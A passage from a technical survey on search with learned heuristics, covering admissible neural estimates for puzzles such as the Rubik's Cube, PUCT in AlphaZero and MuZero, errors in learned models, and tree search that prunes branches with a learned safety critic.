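Ordinary regression trains a network to minimise its average squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Suppose a network can't distinguish three positions whose true distances are 10, 12 and 14. It minimises squared error by estimating 12 for all three, which is 2 too high for the first. An admissible estimate would be at most 10.

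DeepCubeA, a program for the Rubik's Cube and other puzzles, showed that such a network can work well without the guarantee. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) generated training positions by scrambling a solved cube with 1 to 30 random moves. The training target for each position was one move plus the lowest estimate among the positions one move away, so accurate estimates spread outwards from the solved cube. Training used 10 billion examples and took 36 hours.

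The search was a version of weighted A\* that expanded up to 10,000 nodes at a time. It multiplied the path cost by 0.6, which is equivalent to setting w to about 1.67. It solved all 1,000 test cubes. Its solutions were as short as possible for 60.3% of the cubes, two moves too long for 36.4%, and four moves too long for 3.3%.

The researchers also compared the network's estimates with true distances for 100,000 positions. About a third of the estimates were too high, though only 2.6% were too high by more than one move. The weighted A\* bound therefore doesn't apply, as the researchers acknowledged. If it did, it would guarantee a solution of at most about 33 moves for a cube that needs 20. The program did much better than that in these tests, but they can't rule out a much worse result on some other cube.

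### Training against high estimates

Changing what training penalises can recover the guarantee. Li, Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 how a network can learn admissible estimates from an existing admissible estimate, and Futuhi and Sturtevant developed this approach for the Rubik's Cube.

Futuhi and Sturtevant started with the *pattern database*, a table of exact distances for a simplified puzzle. If we ignore everything on the Rubik's Cube except the eight corner pieces, about 88 million arrangements remain, few enough for a computer to calculate how far each is from the solved state. Solving the whole cube also solves its corners, so these distances never exceed those for the whole cube. They trained small networks to reproduce such tables in far less memory.

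The networks give a probability p_k to each possible distance k. For a state with true distance h\* in the simplified puzzle, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{h^*} \left(\frac{k}{h^*}\right)^{\beta} p_k \;-\; \eta \log p_{h^*}$$

The sum excludes probability on distances above h\*. Probability on lower distances counts partially, and β sets how quickly its weight shrinks as the distance falls. The second term, with a small weight η, rewards probability on the exact distance. Suppose the true distance is 8 and the network gives 0.7 to 8, 0.2 to 7 and 0.1 to 9. With β = 1, moving the 0.1 from 9 to 7 lowers the loss's first term from 0.13 to 0.04. The ordinary cross-entropy loss would not change, because it depends only on the probability of the correct distance.

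They compared the new loss with the ordinary one, and with a compressed table of about the same size that stores the lowest distance in each group of states:

| Pieces kept | States in full table | Average distance in full table | Average estimate, new loss | Average estimate, compressed table | Too high, new loss | Too high, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88 million | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 | 0.00003% | 0.2% |
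| 7 edges | 511 million | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 | 0.002% | 1.4% |
| 6 edges | 43 million | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 | 0.009% | 9% |

The compressed table never overestimates the distance. For the corners, the network has a large advantage, and a search using it generated fewer than half as many nodes. For the six edges, the network gains only 0.24 moves on average and loses the guarantee against overestimating.

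These percentages correspond to about 26 states for the corners, 10,000 for the seven edges and 4,000 for the six edges. Because the full table is available, a program can find all of these states and store their correct distances in a short list. Each position of the full cube matches some entry in the table, so the program would then have an admissible estimate for all 4.3 × 10^19 positions.

Most problems have no such table, and then the question is how much training data it takes to trust the estimate on new puzzles. Futuhi and Sturtevant's answer concerns the largest overestimate on a puzzle's best path. With probability 1 − δ, its average over new puzzles exceeds its average over N training puzzles by at most the order of

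$$\hat{H}\sqrt{\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of states and Ĥ is the largest value the overestimate can take. To bring this term down to a tenth of Ĥ, N has to be about 100 times n. That is far more work than checking every state once. For neural networks they proved a version that depends mainly on the number of weights and layers, which helps when the puzzle is much larger than the network.

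Both versions assume that the new puzzles come from the same distribution as the training puzzles, and both bound only an average.

### What a test without violations proves

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tried to get admissible estimates without a table of true distances. The method lowers each training target by 0.1 and penalises estimates above the target 100 times as heavily as those below it. After training, it subtracts the largest overestimate found on 10,000 validation positions from each estimate as a safety margin.

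Sahay tested the networks on another 10,000 positions per puzzle. A network trained with ordinary squared error overestimated the distance for 34% of positions in the 8-puzzle (sliding tiles on a three-by-three board) and 24% on a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The cautious network overestimated none of the test positions on either puzzle, but it made the search slower. With a limit of 1,000 nodes, A\* solved 58% of the 2×2×2 cubes using the cautious network and 74% using the ordinary one.

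Despite the ordinary network's violations, A\* still found a shortest solution every time on the 8-puzzle. One likely reason is that any two solutions to the same 8-puzzle position differ in length by an even number of moves, so a solution that isn't the shortest is at least two moves too long. By Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound, A\* can return such a solution only if the estimate is at least 2 too high somewhere on the best path.

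The result for the small cube is weaker than it looks, because Sahay checked the estimates against the number of scrambling moves instead of the true distance. The true distance can be shorter, since moves in a scramble can cancel out. Suppose ten random moves leave a cube six moves from solved and the network estimates nine. The estimate is three too high, but it passes the check because nine is less than ten. The safety margin, which Sahay describes as conservative, can be too small for the same reason, since it misses part or all of the overestimate whenever a scramble contains wasted moves.

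A third puzzle, Lights Out on a three-by-three grid, shows that a test sample can miss overestimates. The ordinary network's estimates were never too high on the 10,000 test positions, but when Sahay checked all 512 states of the puzzle, they were too high for 69 of them (13.48%). Random scrambles produce some states much more often than others, so the sample may have missed these 69, though the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The cautious network's estimates were not too high for any of the 512 states, which proves that it is admissible for this puzzle.

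When a full check is impossible, a sample with no violations supports only a statistical claim. If 10,000 independent draws contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03% for states drawn in the same way. With a uniform sample, there could still be up to about 54 violations among the 8-puzzle's roughly 180,000 states, and about 10^16 among those of the full Rubik's Cube. Sahay also applies this reasoning to states outside the test distribution, but it doesn't hold there, because a sample of scrambles provides no information about how often the network errs on states that scrambles never produce.

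A violation rate also does not limit the size of the errors, and the cost bound depends on the largest error on the best path. Ordinary use of the program may not reveal the remaining errors, because A\* postpones the states with the highest totals.

### Correcting the estimate with search results

Searches can supply the missing information if they start from the right states. *Obtaining Approximately Admissible Heuristic Functions through Deep Reinforcement Learning and A\* Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2021), by much of the team behind DeepCubeA, corrects estimates using the lower bounds on solution cost that even unfinished A\* searches can provide. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the queue always contains a node on an optimal path whose total (cost so far plus estimated remaining cost) is at most the optimal cost. So if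 the lowest total in the queue is 12 when the search runs out of time, every solution costs at least 12.

The method first gives each state in a set a lower bound of zero. In each round, it adjusts the network's estimates so that none exceeds its state's lower bound, runs A\* from those states, and raises the bounds with the results. It repeats these rounds until the bounds stop rising. In the two-route example, if M is in the set, its estimate drops from 5 to 0 in the first round, and A\* then opens it.

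On a million positions of the 15-puzzle, the correction reduced the share of estimates that were too high from 71.37% to 0.0019%, or 19 positions. With the corrected estimates, A\* found a shortest path for all 500 test positions of the 15-puzzle and all 500 of the 24-puzzle. The correction is approximate because it checks only states in the chosen set. A search can reach other states whose estimates are still too high, which can make the new lower bounds too high. Using a larger set reduced the number of overestimates.

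Generalized Search for Planning instead learns from the solutions its search finds. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, ran weighted A\* with w = 2 on training problems, used the results to improve the estimates, and then searched again. The cost of the rest of a solution is an upper bound on the remaining cost from each state along it, so the method caps the training target at that value. If the search has found a 12-step route from some state and the network's own calculation gives a target of 15, training uses 12. Dead ends get a fixed penalty. The researchers removed three parts of the method in turn and found that the caps on the targets mattered most.

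The caps apply only to states on solutions that the search has found. In the two-route example, M is on none of them, so its estimate of 5 can persist from round to round, like the robot's low value for L, unless training on other states happens to lower it. The search also never reopens a state, and nothing keeps the estimates below the true costs, so the factor of 2 is not guaranteed here.

The combination worked well on familiar kinds of problem. In the Sokoban test from the previous section, always taking the move with the best estimate solved 681 of 1,000 levels. Weighted A\* with the same network solved them all, averaging 207 expansions, compared with 1,522 for the best policy-guided search. On the five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, however, the program never found a solution during training, so it had no successes to learn from and solved none of the test puzzles.

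Aichmüller and colleagues also tested the networks on problems much larger than those in training, from ten domains of a 2023 planning competition. In Blocksworld, training problems had at most 29 blocks and test problems had up to 488. Search often solved fewer of these larger problems than taking the move the network rated best at each step. This simpler method solved every test problem in Blocksworld and in Spanner, where the task is to collect tools and tighten nuts. Weighted A\* solved 79% in Blocksworld and 27% in Spanner. Search did better in only two of the ten domains, Sokoban and Floortile.

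Part of the reason is the number of available actions, which ran into the millions in some test problems and quickly used up a budget of 10,000 expansions. The researchers also found that the estimates still ranked actions within a state well but were no longer reliable for comparing distant states. Suppose the estimated distance to the goal is 10 too high throughout one part of a large problem and 50 too high throughout another. A program that only compares neighbouring moves can still find its way through the second part, since every option there has the same error. Weighted A\* compares nodes from both parts in a single queue, so it delays exploring the second part even if the shortest solution runs through it.

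## AlphaZero and MuZero, where a learned policy decides which moves are examined

Levin tree search relies on a learned policy, and A\* on an estimate of the remaining distance. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, uses both a policy and a value function. Its neural network takes a position in chess, shogi or Go and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, searches in the same way but must also learn how the game works. In both programs, the policy's probabilities, or *priors*, strongly influence which moves the search examines within its budget.

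### The PUCT rule

Both programs run Monte Carlo tree search with a selection rule called PUCT. At each node, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

$$\text{PUCT}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, on a scale from 0 to 1. A move that the search hasn't tried yet starts with a Q of 0. P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all the moves at that node. The factor c sets the weight of the prior relative to the results. In the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave for MuZero, it grows slowly with the number of visits:

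$$c = 1.25 + \ln\frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

After 800 visits c is still only 1.29.

The 1 in PUCT's denominator keeps an untried move's bonus finite and proportional to its prior, so the search can skip the move altogether. UCT divides by the number of visits alone, which makes an untried move's bonus infinite, so the search tries every move at a node once before it tries any of them twice. On an empty Go board, with 361 legal moves, that would use almost half of an 800-simulation budget.

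### How long a low prior delays a move

Suppose the search has tried all the moves at a node except one, and the best of them leads the untried move by Δ in average result. The leading move has had so many visits that its own bonus is close to zero. The search therefore turns to the untried move once c × P × √N exceeds Δ, which happens when

$$N > \left(\frac{\Delta}{c\,P}\right)^2$$

With c fixed at 1.25, a prior of 0.001 and a deficit of 0.2, the first visit comes after about 25,600 simulations. With MuZero's growing c, it comes after about 13,000. (The leading move's small remaining bonus adds roughly a tenth to both numbers.) Other values give very different delays:

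| Prior | Deficit | First visit, c fixed at 1.25 | First visit, MuZero's growing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 256 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 25,600 | 13,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 2.56 million | 260,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 160,000 | 43,000 |

Since an untried move has a Q of 0, its deficit equals the leading move's average. MuZero rescales the averages so that the lowest value found in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A leading move is likely to be high on that scale, so deficits of 0.5 or more are probably common.

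MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. With a deficit of 0.2, the search tries only moves with priors above about 0.55% in 800 simulations, or above about 2.3% in 50. These limits are soft because √N grows without bound, so with enough simulations the search tries any move with a prior above zero.

Levin tree search would reach the same move much sooner. It opens a single step with probability 0.001 within 1/0.001 = 1,000 expansions, regardless of any value function's estimates. Making the prior ten times smaller lengthens the delay tenfold in Levin search and a hundredfold in PUCT with a fixed c.

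One visit may not be enough to correct the mistake, because it returns only the value function's estimate of the position after the move. If that estimate is also too low, and the move stays 0.2 behind, the bonus has to grow again before the search revisits the move. With c fixed, the second visit comes at about 102,400 simulations and the third at about 230,400. A move that both the policy and the value function underrate can therefore go almost unexamined, like cell L in the four-cell example. The policy and the value function come from one network trained on the same games, so they may well be wrong about the same positions.

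The omission can also carry over into training. The policy learns to match the share of visits each move received during the search, so an unvisited move gets a target of zero, which lowers its prior further. To counter this, AlphaZero and MuZero add random noise to the priors at the root during training games and sometimes play a move other than the most visited one. MuZero can learn even when each search misses some moves. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on the video game *Ms. Pacman* with only six simulations per decision, fewer than the eight available actions, it learned an effective policy, though larger simulation budgets led to much higher scores.

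### Errors that more simulations leave in place

With a larger budget, the search examines moves it had neglected, but the evaluator still supplies the values at the leaves. In the bound by Shah and colleagues, the evaluator's largest error ε contributes γ^H ε at search depth H, and running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. How fast the sampling error shrinks depends on the number of moves and the gap between the best two, so it can stay large for a long time when those two are nearly equal.

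Shah and colleagues' theorem applies to a version of UCT, not to PUCT. The bonus in that version is proportional to t^(1/4)/√s, where t is the number of visits to the parent and s the number to the child. They point out that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used a broadly similar bonus, √t/s. But the search they analyze has no prior and gives every untried move an infinite bonus, so it cannot leave a move out the way PUCT can. The theorem also bounds the error in the root's value, not the loss from choosing the wrong move.

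Searching deeper reduces the evaluator's share of the error slowly. With γ = 0.99, fifty steps still leave about 61% of it, and reducing it to 10% takes about 230 steps. In *Pong*, according to *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, a search with 50 simulations has an average depth of about 15 steps. With the discount of 0.997 that MuZero used in Atari games, that depth would leave 96% of the error. In board games the programs don't discount, so searching deeper reduces the evaluator's error only when the search reaches the end of the game and finds the real result.

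Nobody knows how large ε is for a program like AlphaZero. Only the leaves below the current root can affect the estimate, but with ten moves per position there are 10^50 of them fifty steps down, so tests can cover only a tiny sample. If the network rates even one lost position among them as a sure win, ε is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bound allows any value. Such positions exist in Go, where researchers have beaten very strong programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

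Shah and colleagues also studied how many samples are needed to guarantee a small ε. They described each state by d numbers between 0 and 1 and assumed that nearby states have similar values. Their method runs the search from randomly chosen states and estimates the value of any other state by averaging the results from nearby ones. To get the largest error below ε, it needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4). They also proved a lower limit for any method that grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+2), so no other method can do much better in general. If ten numbers describe a state, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples with their method, and the lower limit rises about 4,000-fold. Both factors grow with d, which would be 361 for a Go position described by one number per point.

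### A bound that includes model error

MuZero's search has another source of error, since it predicts the results of moves instead of looking them up. A recent bound for a MuZero-style search takes this into account. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, designed a planner that uses PUCT to choose among a set of learned subgoals, each of which may take many steps to carry out. With probability 1 − δ, the value it loses by picking the wrong subgoal is at most

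$$2\gamma^H \varepsilon \;+\; 2\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,m \;+\; K\sqrt{\frac{\ln(A/\delta)}{N_{\min}}}$$

The first part is the discounted leaf error again. In the second part, m is the model's largest error per step, which combines errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. In the last part, A is the number of options at the root, N_min is the number of visits to the least-visited option, and K is a constant that depends on the largest possible return.

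Searching deeper reduces the leaf error's contribution to the bound and increases the model error's. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 lowers the multiplier on ε from 1.9 to 1.2 and raises the multiplier on m from 9.8 to 79. A deeper search lowers the bound only if ε is more than m/(1 − γ), here 100 times the model's error per step. If the model is less accurate than that, searching deeper raises the bound, however many simulations the program can run.

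The bound depends on the prior through N_min. Wang and colleagues note that the sampling error shrinks as 1/√N if the search satisfies a *root-coverage condition*, under which every option gets at least some fixed fraction of an equal share of the simulations. If an option's prior is so low that the search never tries it, N_min is zero and the bound is infinite.

PUCT is likely to violate this condition even with a huge budget, because its visits to a clearly inferior option grow only as √N. With c fixed at 1.25, an option with a prior of 0.001 and a lasting deficit of 0.2 gets about 19 of 10 million visits, whereas even a tenth of an equal share among 20 options would be 50,000. The proof also assumes that the estimates at the root converge at the usual statistical rate, which Shah and colleagues had to prove for their version of UCT.

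Wang and colleagues tested the planner on two problems. In planning routes among 500 locations over several days, it scored 31.6 on average, compared with 15.9 for a version that picks subgoals without search. In choosing people in a 500-person network to spread a message, the average scores were 324 and 307. These averages don't measure the size of the terms in the bound. The planner also remained strong with little or no search at decision time, so much of the benefit of planning may have come from using it in training.

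### When more search leads to worse moves

In both bounds, the sampling error shrinks as the number of simulations grows. However, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found games in which more search can lead to worse decisions even when the rules are known exactly. Researchers had known since the 1980s that searching deeper with older methods can have the same effect, called *lookahead pathology*, in some artificial games.

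Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of two-player games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 0, no move loses a won position, and at 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move.

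The researchers generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for every combination of settings they tested. They drew the evaluator's estimates at random from the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions, so the estimates were realistic but often wrong. They then ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations and compared how often it chose a correct first move.

At a critical rate of 1, more search made the choice worse regardless of the number of moves per position, the exploration constant or the source of the estimates. At 0.9, this effect appeared mainly in games with many moves per position and with a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

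Averaging can cause this even if the evaluator makes no errors. For example, in a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of positions that are wins for the player is 100% immediately after the winning move and 0% immediately after the losing move. One move later the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with each move, and after seven moves the shares are 67.2% and 66.4%. A search that explores evenly takes most of its average from the deepest positions, because they are the most numerous, so the two moves look more alike as the search goes deeper.

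Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, with a perfect evaluator and a critical rate of 1, this happens if the exploration constant is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), where N is the search budget. For 1,000 simulations, this threshold is about 8,500, thousands of times larger than the usual settings. In the experiments, however, the effect often appeared with much smaller constants.

It is uncertain whether this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for samples of about 20,000 chess positions, and 40–50% of positions had a rate above 0.9. But real chess mixes positions with high and low rates, whereas each artificial game has a single rate. UCT also had little trouble in the older artificial games that first revealed the effect. The experiments didn't include PUCT, and the researchers left other selection rules to future work. An accurate prior would concentrate visits on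 a few good moves, which should reduce the harm from even averaging, but a poor prior could concentrate them on bad moves.

### Searching in a learned model

AlphaZero uses an exact simulator to compute the position each move leads to. MuZero replaces the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with what happened in real games, up to five steps ahead. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real position, as long as these predictions are accurate.

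MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training, and MuZero played as well as a program with the exact rules. In Atari games, scores rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because the Atari models were less accurate.

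*Demystifying MuZero Planning* later found a similar difference with much smaller networks. More simulations improved play in nine-by-nine Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. They made no difference in *Pong*, which the program had already mastered. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, scores fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations. Averaging many estimates greatly reduced the value errors in Go but had no significant effect on them in *Pong*, probably because most of the errors there were in the same direction.

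### Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one

PUCT sends most simulations along moves that the policy favours. MuZero also plays those moves most often, so they make up most of the data that trains its model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether the policy therefore keeps the search in states where the model is accurate.

They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on *Breakout*. They then compared the rewards that the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the real games gave. The errors were close to zero for very short sequences but grew with length, and they were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at predicting how well the same agent's later, better policies would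 do. A search that uses such a model can miss a better plan because the model predicts too little reward for it.

In the main test, He and colleagues replaced the learned prior with a uniform one and the value function's estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the exact rules and let the policy play without search.

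| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far less well than with the exact rules | With enough simulations, better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | With enough simulations, better than the policy alone |
| *Breakout* | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy alone |

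A good prior speeds up any search by directing it to good moves early. If that were its only benefit, its advantage over a uniform prior should fade as the search budget grows. The advantage did fade when the search used the exact rules, but it shrank much more slowly with the learned model. In Cart Pole, the researchers also measured the model's errors along the paths the search followed and found them smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one.

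This is good evidence that the prior protects the search from the model's errors, though the direct measurement comes from one simple game after only 2,000 training steps. The complete failures in Lunar Lander and *Breakout* may also overstate the problem for MuZero itself, which normally uses its value function at the leaves instead of random play. Random play continues for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*, far beyond the five or ten steps over which the model was trained.

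If the prior does have this protective effect, running more simulations has a drawback with a learned model that it doesn't have with AlphaZero's exact simulator. The extra simulations go increasingly to moves with low priors. This helps the search recover from mistakes in the policy, but the learned model predicts the results of those moves least accurately. The falling scores in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman* fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that deeper searches accumulate more error along every path.

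### Imagined moves after the game is over

MuZero's search can also enter situations that could never arise in a real game. It checks the legality of moves only at the root, so deeper in the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point. It also has no rule for recognising the end of a game, so it can carry on after one side has won.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* examined such states in Gomoku by training an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures of the board. The pictures were accurate for legal positions but blurry for impossible ones. In one search tree, the search continued after Black had won and reached positions in which White also had five in a row, but the value estimate still correctly favoured Black.

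To test this more widely, the researchers continued each of 500 games for 100 imagined moves past its end. The values remained accurate for about ten moves and then got worse. Some of this accuracy comes from training, where MuZero treats a finished game as staying in its final state forever and so learns to keep predicting the same result. But training covers only five steps ahead, so the network extended the pattern to about twice that distance.

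Errors beyond ten moves matter only if the search reaches that depth. A larger share of imagined states fell past the end of the game when the game was nearly over and when the search tree was larger, for instance with 1,600 simulations. But larger budgets improved play in Gomoku, so the errors didn't outweigh the benefits at the sizes tested. The researchers also examined real positions from the earliest training games, which were no longer used to train the final network. Although these positions were legal, the network's predictions were generally less accurate on them than on positions from recent games.

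### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

PUCT's formula does not measure how reliable an estimate is. Two moves with the same average, prior and number of visits get the same score, even if one leads to positions like those in the training data and the other does not. Averaging over many leaves can cancel random noise, but not an error that arises because the network was not trained on similar positions.

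Oren, Spaan and Böhmer (2022), in *E-MCTS*, developed a search that keeps track of this kind of uncertainty. Each simulation returns a variance as well as a value. In the simplest case, where the errors at different steps are independent, the variance of the return along a path of T steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{2k}\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \gamma^{2T}\sigma_T^2$$

Here σ_k is the uncertainty (standard deviation) of the predicted reward at step k, and σ_T is that of the value at the leaf. For a ten-step path with γ = 0.99, an uncertainty of 0.1 in each reward and 0.5 in the leaf value, the uncertainty of the whole return is about 0.54, and most of it comes from the leaf.

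In a learned model, a wrong prediction at one step distorts all the later ones, so the method also tracks uncertainty about the hidden state. At each step, it scales the existing uncertainty by how strongly the next predicted state depends on the current one, then adds the model's new uncertainty.

The program still needs to measure how unfamiliar a state is. In a small problem, it can count visits to each state. For larger problems, Oren and colleagues describe *random network distillation*, which uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on states the agent has visited. On a new kind of state, the two networks' outputs usually differ, and the size of the difference serves as a measure of novelty.

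A program can use the resulting margin in two opposite ways. Greshler and colleagues gave the example of two actions with estimated values of 15 ± 10 and 20 ± 2. Adding the margins gives 25 and 22, so the program investigates the first action, which is less familiar. Subtracting them gives 5 and 18, so it avoids that action. Oren and colleagues added the uncertainty to make the agent explore. They tested the method on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent finds the main reward only by taking one specific long sequence of actions. Their agent did significantly better than agents that explored without planning, including one that used a more sophisticated exploration method.

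That result supports using uncertainty to seek out new states, but it doesn't show whether subtracting uncertainty would keep a search away from states where its evaluator fails. An agent that explores too eagerly learns from the states it visits, but a cautious agent that mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one gets no warning before it acts. The networks' own error estimates did little to help in Greshler and colleagues' mazes and may not prevent such mistakes.

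MuZero's hidden states make the problem harder because they only need to keep information that helps predict rewards, values and policies, so two different real positions can share one hidden state. If a new position has the same hidden state as a familiar one, a novelty measure based on hidden states will rate it as familiar, and the search will use too small a margin for it.

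## Tree search that prunes branches with a learned safety critic

AlphaZero's search delays moves with low priors but eventually tries them if it runs long enough. A search with a *safety critic* can rule actions out altogether. The critic is a learned function that predicts how much harm an action will lead to, and the search prunes branches whose predicted harm is too high. It never explores those branches, so both safety and reward depend on predictions about unexplored states.

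### Maximising reward under a cost limit

A *constrained decision problem* attaches a cost as well as a reward to each action. The agent has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a limit ĉ:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \hat{c}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. The limit applies to the total cost per episode, averaged over many episodes. If we ignore the discount, a policy whose total cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 1.

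Cost-Constrained Monte Carlo Planning (CC-MCP), which Jongmin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns planning under a cost limit into an ordinary search by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. With λ = 3, a plan with reward 10 and cost 2 scores 4, so the search prefers a harmless plan with reward 6. With λ = 1, the first plan scores 8 and the search prefers it instead. CC-MCP raises λ when the estimated cost at the root is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Because it has to adjust λ during the search, it spends many simulations on dangerous plans. Its cost estimates also come from the planning simulator, which has to be fast and may therefore be inaccurate.

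*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) moves cost estimation to a training phase before deployment. It uses a slow, accurate simulator for training and a fast, rough one for planning.

### How C-MCTS trains its critic

The critic is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the total discounted cost that follows from taking an action in a state. Each network's training target is the cost of the next step plus its own discounted prediction for the step after that. These targets vary less than the costs of complete simulated episodes, which CC-MCP averages.

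The critic's accuracy matters most in states where one action keeps the agent within the limit and another exceeds it. A policy that is already safe may rarely visit such states, so the program collects data at several values of λ. It runs tree search in the accurate simulator, compares the average cost with the limit, adjusts λ and repeats until the cost is just under the limit. The critic learns from all of these episodes, which range from reckless at low values of λ to cautious at high values.

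The program then tests the new critic in the accurate simulator. If the agent still exceeds the limit, the program collects more data, using the latest critic to prune the search, and trains again.

### The pruning rule

At deployment, C-MCTS selects nodes, runs simulations and backs up rewards exactly as UCT does. The critic is active only in the expansion step. When the search reaches a leaf t steps below the root, the ensemble predicts the future cost of each available action. If the standard deviation of the networks' predictions is above a threshold σ_max, the program ignores the prediction and expands the branch. Otherwise it takes the average prediction q and prunes the branch if

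$$C_{\text{path}} + \gamma^t q > \hat{c}$$

where C_path is the discounted cost of the actions between the root and the leaf.

Suppose the limit is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the leaf is one step below the root with a path cost of 0.6. If the critic predicts 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05, so the program prunes the branch. If the critic predicted 0.4, the total would be 0.96 and the program would keep the branch.

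The search ranks the surviving branches by reward alone, so it does not favour a branch with a predicted total cost of zero over one with 0.99. If riskier actions earn more reward, the search moves towards the cost limit, where even a slight underestimate of cost can let through a branch that exceeds the limit.

### Expanding or pruning in doubt

The predictions of networks in an ensemble tend to differ most for states unlike their training data. Suppose five networks predict costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 2.1 for the action in the example. The average of 0.8 would bring the total to 1.32, well over the limit. But the standard deviation is about 0.84, so with σ_max = 0.5 the program ignores the prediction and expands the branch. As written, the algorithm would expand the branch even if the path's cost were already above 1, because only a trusted prediction can cause pruning.

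The search can expand a branch without committing the agent to it, and further down it may return to familiar states, where the critic can prune again. If the states remain unfamiliar, the critic offers the least protection, because the search ranks them by reward as if there were no cost limit.

Pruning branches when the networks disagree would instead close off unfamiliar regions. The agent would lose any good route through them and collect no data that could show the route was safe. If the networks disagreed about every action at the root, the program would have no action left to choose and would need a fallback. The fallback could be to stop, but stopping a car on a motorway is also unsafe.

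In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), which deals with reasoning by language models, the program checks whether an optimistic estimate would make an uncertain candidate competitive with the best trusted one before eliminating it. If so, the program evaluates the candidate further by making repeated passes through the same network with random parts switched off. These passes reduce the noise in the estimate but add no information about states that training never covered.

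All of these rules rely on disagreement between networks to detect unfamiliar inputs. But networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, and C-MCTS then acts on it as if it were correct.

### Rocksample

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS mainly on Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid containing good and bad rocks. The rover earns 10 for each good rock it collects and 10 for leaving on the right side, and loses 10 for each bad rock. It can check a rock's quality with a sensor, which is less reliable at a distance. Each measurement adds 1, before discounting, to a total that must not exceed 1 on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, a single measurement at the start reaches this limit, but a rover that waits 14 steps can take two.

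C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP with about a thousandth of the planning iterations:

| Grid and number of rocks | CC-MCP reward | CC-MCP iterations | C-MCTS reward | C-MCTS iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 2^20 | 13.93 | 2^10 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 2^20 | 11.0 | 2^10 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 2^20 | 7.14 | 2^10 |

Over 100 episodes per setting, C-MCTS kept its average cost closest to the limit without going over and had the fewest episodes above the limit. Ordinary tree search with the best fixed λ earned similar rewards but exceeded the limit in many more episodes. Pruning also made the search trees narrower and usually deeper for the same number of iterations.

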